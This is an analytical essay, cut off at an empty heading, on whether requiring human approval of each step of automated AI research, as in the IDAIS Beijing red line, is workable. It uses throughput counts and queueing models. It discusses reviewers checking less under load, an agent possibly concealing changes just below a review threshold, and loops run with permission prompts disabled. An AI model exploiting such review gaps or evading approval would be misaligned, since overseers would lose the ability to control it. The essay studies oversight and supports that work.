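# Can human approval of each step keep pace with automated AI research?

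## The human approval condition and the automated experiment loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds an even better one. Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1965 and stayed theoretical for half a century. AI companies are now working towards it in earnest. Anthropic, one of these companies, writes in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

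Scientists and campaigners have proposed international "red lines" for AI, which are limits that no developer should cross. One of them would forbid an AI system to improve itself without a person's explicit approval. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many actions without a person prompting each one, already run experiments on how to train AI models. An agent can change the code that trains a model, test the change within minutes and start on the next, day and night. If a person had to approve every change, they would face a new decision every few minutes. How badly the rule conflicts with this process depends on exactly what the person has to approve, which the best-known version of the rule does not specify.

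### The Beijing statement

That version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first red line is that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making exact copies and creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Four more red lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these.

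Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories. They include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, and both of their companies build large models. The list on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield. The newsletter pointed out that signing created no binding duty.

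The clause concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a laboratory that merely told its agents to ask first might not comply. Something would have to stop an agent from going ahead without approval. The clause also requires "assistance", which, taken literally, means that a person must do part of the work as well as consent to it. Later versions tend to drop this requirement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, quotes the clause with "explicit human approval" alone. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gives as an example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The word "significantly" creates another problem, because an automated loop progresses in small steps, which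 could add up to a clearly significant improvement even if no single step counted as one.

The Beijing statement does not specify which unit a person must approve, how long an approval lasts, or who the person is, so an engineer at a keyboard would seem to satisfy its wording. The dialogues' later Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, makes developers responsible for demonstrating to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like Beijing's, but it also leaves the unit of approval undefined. The Global Call leaves definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats, and asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

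This is a defect by the standards of people who favour red lines. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which Russell contributed, calls for the prohibited behaviour to be well defined and measurable. An inspector could not tell whether a laboratory was in breach of the Beijing clause without first knowing whether an earlier approval covers a later change.

### Two readings of "approval"

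On one reading, the condition requires per-step approval, meaning that no step runs until a person has approved it. A step is the unit of work that needs its own approval, which might be a single command, an experiment, a change that the loop retains, or a whole training run. An argument about "each step" means little until someone specifies the unit.

On the other reading, a person approves a programme, such as "improve the training of this model, with this much computing power, until Friday". Whatever the agent does within those terms counts as approved.

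The word "explicit" suggests approval of each step, since a person can hardly be said to have explicitly approved a change they have never heard of. The rest of the Beijing text suggests approval of larger units. Its enforcement plan calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and a large training run is a far coarser unit than an edit to a file. The signatories were probably thinking of new models rather than edits.

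Hadfield, one of the signatories, has since returned to the clause. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply it to laboratories where AI writes most of the code. They argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and that a laboratory complies only if its people understand the output they accept. They propose that auditors test this by questioning staff about a "contribution", which may include hundreds of agent runs. So Hadfield, at least, does not seem to require a decision on every run, but a signature on a research plan would not satisfy her if nobody could explain afterwards what the agents had done.

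Current practice is closer to programme approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. The person gives approval at the level of the task, and the definition does not require them to understand how Claude produced the result.

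### How an automated research loop works

The clearest example of the process on the other side of the conflict is a small one. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published a program that lets an agent do machine-learning research overnight. As Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, it trains a small language model on a single graphics processor, and three files matter:

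- `program.md` holds the instructions in plain language. A person writes and revises it.
- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training) and the training loop. The agent edits this file, and everything in it is fair game.
- `prepare.py` prepares the data and computes the score. Nobody changes it, so that all experiments face the same test.

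The person starts an ordinary coding agent, points it to the instructions and lets it go. From then on the cycle is:

1. The agent proposes a change and edits `train.py`.
2. The program trains the model for five minutes, however large or small the change has made it.
3. The agent reads one number, the validation bits per byte. This measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better.
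4. If the number has improved, the agent keeps the edit, and the next experiment builds on it. Otherwise the agent reverts the file.
5. The agent thinks of another change and begins again.

An experiment is one pass from edit to measured result, and a kept change is an edit that survives the fourth stage. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the design's success to its single unambiguous score and to the time limit, which stops any one failed experiment from using up the computing budget. Both features also remove reasons to consult a person, because a single score needs no interpretation and a bad idea wastes only five minutes.

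Karpathy's setup also removes the remaining occasions for human approval. Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before running certain commands, which is a form of per-step approval, but Karpathy's instructions for starting the loop include the advice to "disable all permissions". In the agent's instruction file, he also tells it never to stop and ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep" (as quoted by the software company Verdent). *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a search for models that are easier to interpret, reuses the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue".

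Strictly speaking, Karpathy's loop does not cross the Beijing line, because the agent adjusts a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on, as Kahn (2026) notes in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. The loop is linked to self-improvement by how Karpathy expects the large laboratories to use it. Swarms of agents would tune small models, the most promising ideas would be tried on larger and larger models, and humans would "(optionally)" contribute at the edges. This process would end in a new system of similar or greater ability, which the Beijing line does cover. Most of the improvement would happen in the thousands of small experiments before that, though none of them would create such a system by itself. A laboratory could therefore claim, with some justification, that only the final training run needs approval.

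Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was merely AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs. Those older methods, such as neural architecture search, generally work through a space of options that people have laid out beforehand, so a person approving a search can tell roughly what could come out of it. Karpathy replied that autoresearch has a language model writing arbitrary code, with access to the internet. A person who approves that in advance knows much less about what it could produce.

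### Where a person could decide

A human decision could enter the process at six points.

| Point in the process | What the person decides | Unit of approval | Karpathy's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop starts | Are the instructions and limits acceptable? | Programme | A person writes the instructions |
| Before the agent runs a command | May this command run? | Command | Permission prompts off |
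| After the edit, before training | May this trial run? | Experiment | No pause |
| After the score, before the edit stays | Does this change become the new baseline? | Kept change | The agent decides, by the score |
| At intervals | May the loop go on? | Batch of experiments | A person reads the log in the morning |
| Before a larger model adopts the changes | Should this model be trained? | Training run | Outside the loop |

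When a reviewer approves a step determines what the approval can prevent. A reviewer who decides before training can stop an experiment from running. Reviewing only the changes the loop keeps is too late for that and can only prevent a change from staying in place, but the reviewer sees the score and doesn't have to review discarded edits. In either case, the loop must wait for the decision or continue from a change that the reviewer may later refuse.

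Human involvement differs in other research loops. The system in *Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (2026) runs one baseline test, then waits for the user to start the loop. The user may check the loop's ideas from time to time. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), no person intervenes inside the loop.

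*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The user picks one of seven modes, which range from full autonomy, through pauses at three fixed checkpoints, to explicit approval of every stage. Liu, Qiu and colleagues argue that exhaustive step-by-step oversight destroys the efficiency gains of automation, and in their tests people who intervened at a few important decisions got better papers than those produced with full autonomy or approval of every stage. That result concerns the quality of papers, not whether people catch dangerous changes. Still, the burden seemed too heavy even at 23 stages per paper, and a rule requiring approval of each experiment would demand far more decisions.

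### The argument against approval of each step

The case that per-step approval cannot keep up with automated research has four premises:

1. Steps arrive in the thousands each day.
2. Careful review of a step takes minutes.
3. Qualified reviewers are few.
4. An overloaded review must therefore delay the work, grow shallow, cover only a sample, or turn into a general permission.

The first premise depends heavily on which unit humans must approve. It is plausible for commands and experiments at a laboratory that runs many loops in parallel, but false for full-scale training runs. Someone who reads the Beijing clause as a rule about new models therefore does not need to consider the rest of the argument.

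The second is more open to dispute than it may seem. Karpathy confined the agent to one file partly to keep its edits reviewable, and a reviewer can quickly see that a number has changed. But understanding why the agent changed it and what else the change affects takes longer. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which describes an agent that generated theorems in long unattended runs, reports that just determining which of the agent's approaches had advanced and which had failed took substantial review.

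As for the third, the auditors Bodkin and colleagues envisage need the technical qualifications of subject experts and the same kind of introduction to the laboratory's methods that a new engineer gets. Such people are scarce, and most are already busy. The obvious solution is to have a second AI system read the first one's output, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher they quote describes having little choice but to do that. A second system can filter and summarise, but if the person merely confirms its verdict, it is doubtful that this counts as human approval.

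All three can hold without overloading the reviewers. An overload requires "thousands", "minutes" and "few" to combine into more work than the reviewers can do, which may well not be the case for one loop on one machine. The measure to watch is approval latency, the time from a request to the decision, which includes both the wait in the queue and the review itself. When requests keep arriving faster than people can decide them, the wait grows until requests slow down or decisions speed up.

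The fourth premise lists the laboratory's options when reviewers cannot keep pace. The laboratory can pause the work until a reviewer is free. It can tell reviewers to hurry, but then it risks the danger Conitzer describes, in which people no longer understand what is going on but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and doubts that the judge would ever overrule the program. The laboratory can also have people examine some steps and approve the rest without examination. Or it can issue a blanket authorization, a single decision that permits an open-ended class of future steps, which means it has adopted the programme reading, whatever its rulebook calls the arrangement.

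For someone who supports the red line, delay is the least bad of these outcomes. Shallow review, sampling and general permission all let steps go ahead that no person has properly considered. With delay, a person still approves every step, and the work is only slower. A laboratory racing others will strongly dislike this, but a signatory in Beijing who feared losing control of self-improving systems might regard a slower loop as the rule working as intended.

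## How many steps there are to approve

With five minutes of training per experiment, one copy of Karpathy's loop can complete about 12 experiments an hour, or 288 a day. Kahn reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. At 12 an hour it would have run only 576, so either the run lasted longer than two days or some experiments crashed before their five minutes were up. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the program overnight on a model for company data. It completed only 37 experiments, though he reported a 19% gain.

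About 20 of Karpathy's 700 experiments led to a change worth keeping. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Nobody could tell beforehand which experiments would fail, so a person who had to approve each one in advance would have made 700 decisions to get those changes.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a harder problem, which was to find out whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every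 experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale production models.

Anthropic's account gives the hours and cost of this project but not the number of experiments. If each agent ran one experiment per hour, a person would have had to approve 800. At Karpathy's pace of 12 per hour, the number would have been 9,600.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ended in November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. People provided hardware, budgets and topics, and were not supposed to write code, debug or edit. Most of the experiments trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. That averages about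 11 studies and 23,000 reported numbers a day. The later pace was probably higher, because the project began with a single laboratory.

Most of this work didn't lead to anything that would improve an AI system. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. The agents' most common topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. In that area, 11% of their studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of human papers accepted at major conferences. Throughput is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, but it is still the right number for a rule on prior approval, because every experiment would need a decision whether or not it succeeded.

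The agents in this trial also reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agent-run journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each, so machine review could easily keep up with the volume. But referees that read only the text were poor at telling broken drafts from corrected ones. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts and raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

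Very fast loops need results that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) places both autoresearch and Anthropic's supervision project in this category, and reports a test of agents on work that has no such score. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model usage and further credit for experiments. They did all of the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In both runs, the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. More steps would probably not have helped much, because the agents mainly lacked judgment about what to try.

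The evidence for very high throughput comes from work with a clear target, such as making training faster. Such work may still be a large part of AI research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

### One day's work in five units

Suppose a laboratory runs Karpathy's loop on ten machines. At 12 experiments an hour per machine, it completes 2,880 a day. It employs 20 qualified reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing, and a careful review takes ten minutes. The laboratory is tiny by the standards of a leading AI company, but it's large enough to show how much the number of approvals depends on what counts as one step.

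| Unit | Steps per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Command | about 15,000 | Five per experiment: edit the file, save a version, train, read the score, keep or revert |
| Experiment | about 3,000 | 12 an hour on each of ten machines |
| Kept change | about 85 | One experiment in 35, as in Karpathy's run |
| Larger-scale test | about 4 | One test for every 20 kept changes, as in Karpathy's run |
| Full training run | none on most days | A laboratory trains only a few full-scale models a year |

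The laboratory does the same work in every row. Its staff would face 15,000 requests a day if they had to approve every command, but would usually have nothing to approve if the rule covered only full training runs.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures are rough. Five commands per experiment is probably too low, since agents also read files and fix their own bugs. The number of kept changes may be too high, because ten agents working in parallel would sometimes find the same improvement, and the easy improvements run out. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that tried more than 200 configurations in its best project, with most of the gains in the first 50. The number of larger-scale tests depends on how a laboratory groups its changes. Karpathy tested his 20 together, but a more careful laboratory might test each one separately, and so run 85 larger tests a day instead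 of four.

The laboratory also has some control over the count. If an agent puts five edits into one experiment, the number of requests falls by four fifths, but each request becomes harder to review. The count also depends on how experiments are recorded. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) saves one commit, a recorded version of the code, for each hypothesis it accepts. It reverts the code changes for rejected hypotheses and keeps a record of them only in a log, so an inspector who counted commits would see only a fraction of the experiments.

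The length of an experiment matters as much as the unit. If each machine runs one experiment at a time without a break, then

experiments per day = 24 × number of machines ÷ hours per experiment.

In the architecture project just mentioned, the median substantive run took about two and a half hours, and the final validation runs took days. At two and a half hours each, ten machines would complete 96 experiments a day instead of 2,880. *AgentJet* (2026) covers automated research in which a single training run takes hours or days. The 200 configurations in *Deep Researcher Agent* took several weeks, so the system started perhaps ten a day at most. People intervened only every three to five days, mostly to change the general direction, but one person could probably have approved each experiment without much trouble. Automated research ranges from this pace to thousands of experiments a day,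 and the argument against approving each step applies only towards the upper end.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Small loops and academic trials might not reflect what happens at a leading AI company. Anthropic has published more about this than most AI companies, but its figures are rarely direct counts of steps.

The closest available figure to such a count is for single actions. In August 2026 agents on Anthropic's systems made more than a billion decisions, or over 30 million a day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A monitoring system checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A person reviewing only the blocked actions would still have had around 700 cases a day. Many of the decisions probably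 had nothing to do with improving a model, but even a small share of 30 million is far more than people could approve.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as a result. In April, a single engineer oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes to eliminate one class of error, which the engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

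However, lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a thousand lines may be one simple change or a hundred delicate ones. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only so far. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work became faster too, or that much of the new code was not worth writing before. Anthropic's examples of such code include exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

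Counting merged code can also understate the number of approvals needed, because it leaves out failed experiments. Karpathy's agent reverted about 97% of its edits, and none of those would appear in a count of merged lines. An eightfold increase in merged code could accompany an eightfold increase in experiments or a hundredfold one.

The share of research that Claude leads is closer to what the red line is about. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, the figure that Bodkin and colleagues cite. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家, Anthropic calculated this by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude judged the degree of automation.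 Some scepticism is reasonable, since Anthropic used its own model to grade that model's contribution. But even a correct figure would not show how many experiments a task contains.

METR tried to measure the effect of all this on the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main benchmark index gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9,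 and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching its conclusions. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether a shortage of computing power is limiting the number of experiments.

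METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it is less than half. Some of the acceleration comes from extra computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to give its researchers when they become more productive. Which estimate is right hardly matters to a person who has to approve experiments, because faster researchers propose more of them and more computing power lets more of them run.

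### The limit from computing power

There may be fewer steps to approve than these large numbers suggest, because experiments need computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress only 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

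Simple models of research lead to a similar conclusion. Tadepalli uses one by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If labour grows tenfold and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast, because 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies similar reasoning in reverse to METR's estimate. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and training methods, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute requires the methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra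 arrives at roughly ten times, with great uncertainty. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff come to about twelve. A modest acceleration in AI progress can therefore come with a far larger increase in the work someone would have to approve.

How much of that work consists of experiments depends on their size. Researchers interviewed by Forethought said that large experiments are limited by the supply of machines, while small ones are usually limited by the time needed to write the code. Agents remove most of that coding time, so a laboratory can run many more small experiments until its machines are full. Filling a large company's machines would take a great many five-minute experiments on a single processor.

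One of the researchers doubted that many small experiments could replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. For example, training on human feedback might do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 and still work well on GPT-3. The evidence from automated loops is mixed. Karpathy's 20 changes helped a larger model, but Anthropic's supervision result did not transfer cleanly. If small experiments often mislead, most decisions about them would concern changes that never reach an important model. Requiring approval for each experiment would then be more wasteful, but the number of requests would not fall, because laboratories would still test ideas at small scale first, where finding bugs and discarding bad ideas takes less compute.

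Better judgment by the agents would not necessarily help the reviewers either. Some of the interviewees expected AI to choose experiments more wisely and to stop unpromising ones early. Wiser choices would mean fewer experiments per discovery, but a laboratory that keeps its machines busy would still run as many per day, and stopping some early would let it start the next ones sooner.

Computing power therefore limits some kinds of approval much more than others. Full-scale training runs, and to a lesser degree large tests, take up so much of a company's hardware that it can do only a few. These don't number thousands a day, and a person could decide on each one. Kept changes fall in between. The example laboratory produces dozens a day, and at Karpathy's success rate a laboratory would need more than 120 machines to reach a thousand. Ten machines are enough to run thousands of short experiments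 a day. Even if each run took two and a half hours, about 310 machines would be enough, which any large AI company could easily afford. Commands reach thousands a day before any of these do, and agents at Anthropic already take tens of millions of single actions a day.

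## What waiting for approval costs

A review may take only ten minutes, but a request can wait hours in the queue first, even if the laboratory has enough reviewers to handle every request.

### The queue in front of a reviewer

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from two quantities. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests per hour. The service time is how long a reviewer spends on one request, and its average is s. Together they determine utilization, ρ, which is the review work arriving divided by the work the reviewers can do. For a single reviewer,

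ρ = λ × s.

If 4.8 requests arrive per hour and the average review takes ten minutes, the reviewer is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, so utilization is 80%.

Requests still have to wait, because several sometimes arrive close together and some reviews run long. If they arrive at random and independently of each other, the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

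This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, and it multiplies three things:

- ρ/(1 − ρ) is the effect of congestion. It equals 1 at 50% utilization, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, and grows without limit as utilization approaches 100%.
- (1 + c²)/2 is the effect of uneven reviews. Here c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its average. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long, and 1 if their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.
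- s is the average review time.

If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes, requests to a single reviewer wait an average of 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 190 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Including the review, approval takes an average of 50 or 200 minutes. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits before review would be half as long.

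By Little's law, the average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. At 95% utilization, 5.7 requests arrive per hour and wait an average of 190 minutes, so about 18 are waiting at any moment.

Waits are longer when requests come in bursts. John Kingman's approximation, commonly used for irregular arrivals, replaces the 1 in the formula's second factor with a measure of how uneven the gaps between requests are. If that measure is 4 instead of 1, the 40-minute wait becomes 100 minutes. Reviewers who share one queue keep waits much shorter than a reviewer working alone, because each request goes to whoever is free first. For 20 reviewers at 95% utilization, with random arrivals, the mean wait is under eight minutes. A laboratory with a large enough team could therefore keep waits short, if the team can do all the work that arrives and someone is always on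 duty.

### Overload, nights and weekends

The example laboratory meets neither condition. Its 3,000 experiments a day need 500 hours of review, and its 20 reviewers have 120 hours between them. If agents keep submitting requests at that rate, the backlog grows by 2,280 a day. After one day, a new request has more than three days of review ahead of it, and after a week, about 22 days. If reviewers take weekends off, the backlog after a week is 17,400 requests instead of 15,960.

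*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a system for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences. It infers from Little's law that delays grow without limit if the backlog does, so the system would cap the review work that enters the queue in each period and handle the excess separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would require the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity.

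Karpathy's loop would slow down by itself, because its agent needs the result of one experiment before it proposes the next and sends no new requests while it waits for approval. Ten such loops can have at most ten requests open. If the laboratory spread its 120 review hours evenly over day and night, five reviewers would be on duty at any time, and the loops could complete at most 720 experiments a day. No backlog would build up, but three quarters of the experiments would never be run. A backlog would grow only if agents wrote proposals ahead of time.

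Most laboratories would not staff the night shift. If reviewers work the same six hours a day, Monday to Friday, a request sent at a random moment waits almost 17 hours on average before anyone is on duty. A loop that stops for each approval loses even more time than this suggests, because it does nothing while reviewers are off duty. If each experiment takes five minutes and each review takes ten, the loop completes four experiments an hour for 30 hours a week. That is 120 experiments a week, compared with 2,016 if it ran continuously without waiting for approval.

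Records of coding agent use show a similar pattern. In those analysed by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, the median wait for a person's next message is about 86 seconds. But the average is about 40 minutes, one wait in a hundred lasts more than 11 hours, and waiting for people takes up 91.6% of total session time. These waits follow finished work, so they include the time people spend deciding what to ask for next. Still, they suggest that reviewers' typical response time would be a poor guide to a laboratory's total delay, since a few long absences account for most of it.

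In the same project's figures for sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, delays around single commands, including any wait for approval, came to at most 130 of 599 hours. Half of these delays were under 0.16 seconds, too short for a human decision, so most commands evidently ran without a request for approval.

### Rework, and why busy reviewers check less

In the model so far, a review ends when the reviewer decides, but some approved changes turn out to be faulty and come back. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that such returns can make a queue longer even when AI saves time on the average task.

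In their model, tasks arrive at random at a team with a fixed amount of human attention. The team does each task by hand or lets an AI produce a draft, which a reviewer checks for r hours. Longer checks let fewer errors escape, but each additional hour helps less. An escaped error returns to the same team, so the human time for one AI-assisted task is

T = r + M × R,

where M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not, and R is the time needed for the repair.

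In the main example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, every task takes half an hour to check, and 15% need repairs later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes for AI-assisted work. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At that rate, the manual team is so busy that the lower average time matters more than the occasional long repair.

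The effect can be much larger for short reviews. If a reviewer receives 3.6 requests an hour and spends exactly ten minutes on each, the mean wait is 7.5 minutes. If one approved change in a hundred also needs a four-hour repair by the same reviewer, the average work per request rises only from 10 to 12.4 minutes, but the mean wait rises to about 85 minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI can let an overloaded team keep up only if it handles enough of the tasks, and if checking its output plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the work by hand. In the example laboratory, a tool that summarised experiments for the reviewers would have to cut the human time per experiment, including later repairs, to below 2.4 minutes to stop the queue growing.

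Their other main result is about how carefully people check. After a glance at a draft, the reviewer estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An escaped error costs K, and each hour of review costs θ, because other tasks have to wait. The reviewer's skill, κ, determines how quickly checking reduces the risk. The best review time r minimises

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr).

The first term is the cost of the time and the second is the expected cost of an error that survives the review. The solution is to check only drafts for which

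π > θ/(κ × K).

As the queue gets busier, θ rises and so does this threshold. More drafts go through unchecked, and the rest get less time. In one worked example, the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329 when riskier drafts become more common. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error gets about half an hour of review before the change and none after it. Even careful, hardworking reviewers therefore check less when there are more errors to find.

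These numbers come from Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrative parameters, not from observed reviewers. The policy is rational only for the costs the reviewer counts. If K covers the repair of a failed experiment but not the loss of control the red line is meant to prevent, the reviewer will check too little by the rule's standards. The laboratory could tell reviewers to assume a higher K, but then they would check more, the queue would lengthen and θ would rise again. The model also assumes that errors are accidental. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an adversary who knows the threshold can aim just below it, which matters a great deal if the worry is that an agent might conceal something.

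### Approval time relative to experiment time

How much a given wait matters depends on what it holds up. If one experiment takes time E and its approval takes time D, a chain of experiments in which each builds on the last completes

1/(E + D)

experiments per unit of time. For Karpathy's loop, E is five minutes, which gives 288 experiments a day without approval. A ten-minute approval cuts this to 96, even with no queue and a reviewer on duty day and night. In general, the chain takes 1 + D/E times as long as it would without approval, so the ratio D/E decides whether approval is cheap or crippling.

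The table shows how much of its full speed a chain keeps.

| Approval latency | 5-minute experiment | 2.5-hour experiment | 30-day training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (no queue) | 33% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 50 minutes (one reviewer at 80% utilization) | 9% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 200 minutes (one reviewer at 95% utilization) | 2% | 43% | 99.5% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 9% | 97% |

Waiting a day for approval before each 30-day training run reduces the number of runs completed in a given time by about 3%, and even a week of deliberation would reduce it by only 19%. But a one-day wait before each five-minute experiment almost stops the research loop.

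The slowdown also depends on what a person has to approve. Suppose they review only the changes the loop keeps, and one experiment in 35 produces one. The loop then runs for 175 minutes between approvals, and a ten-minute decision reduces its speed by about 5%. A one-day wait would still reduce it by almost 90%.

There is little direct evidence of how much waiting for approval slows work in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automatic check, instead of the user, decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, people who use this setting ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging) than people who don't. If approval were the only difference between the groups, this would correspond to a D/E ratio of about 0.25.

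The setting probably wasn't the only difference. Users chose it themselves, and Anthropic reports no random assignment. People who already relied heavily on agents, or whose tasks suited long unattended runs, were presumably more likely to choose it and might have shipped more code anyway, which would make 25% too high. But 25% could also be too low as an estimate of how much approving every step reduces output, because many users who kept manual approval had exempted common commands from it. Pull requests also differ in size and value.

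Even a clean version of the figure would mostly reflect people at a keyboard, who can answer a request in seconds. Nuro, a self-driving company and Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight that try to improve a score and have finished changes ready for review by morning. A single permission request at midnight could stop such an agent until someone woke up.

### Amdahl's law

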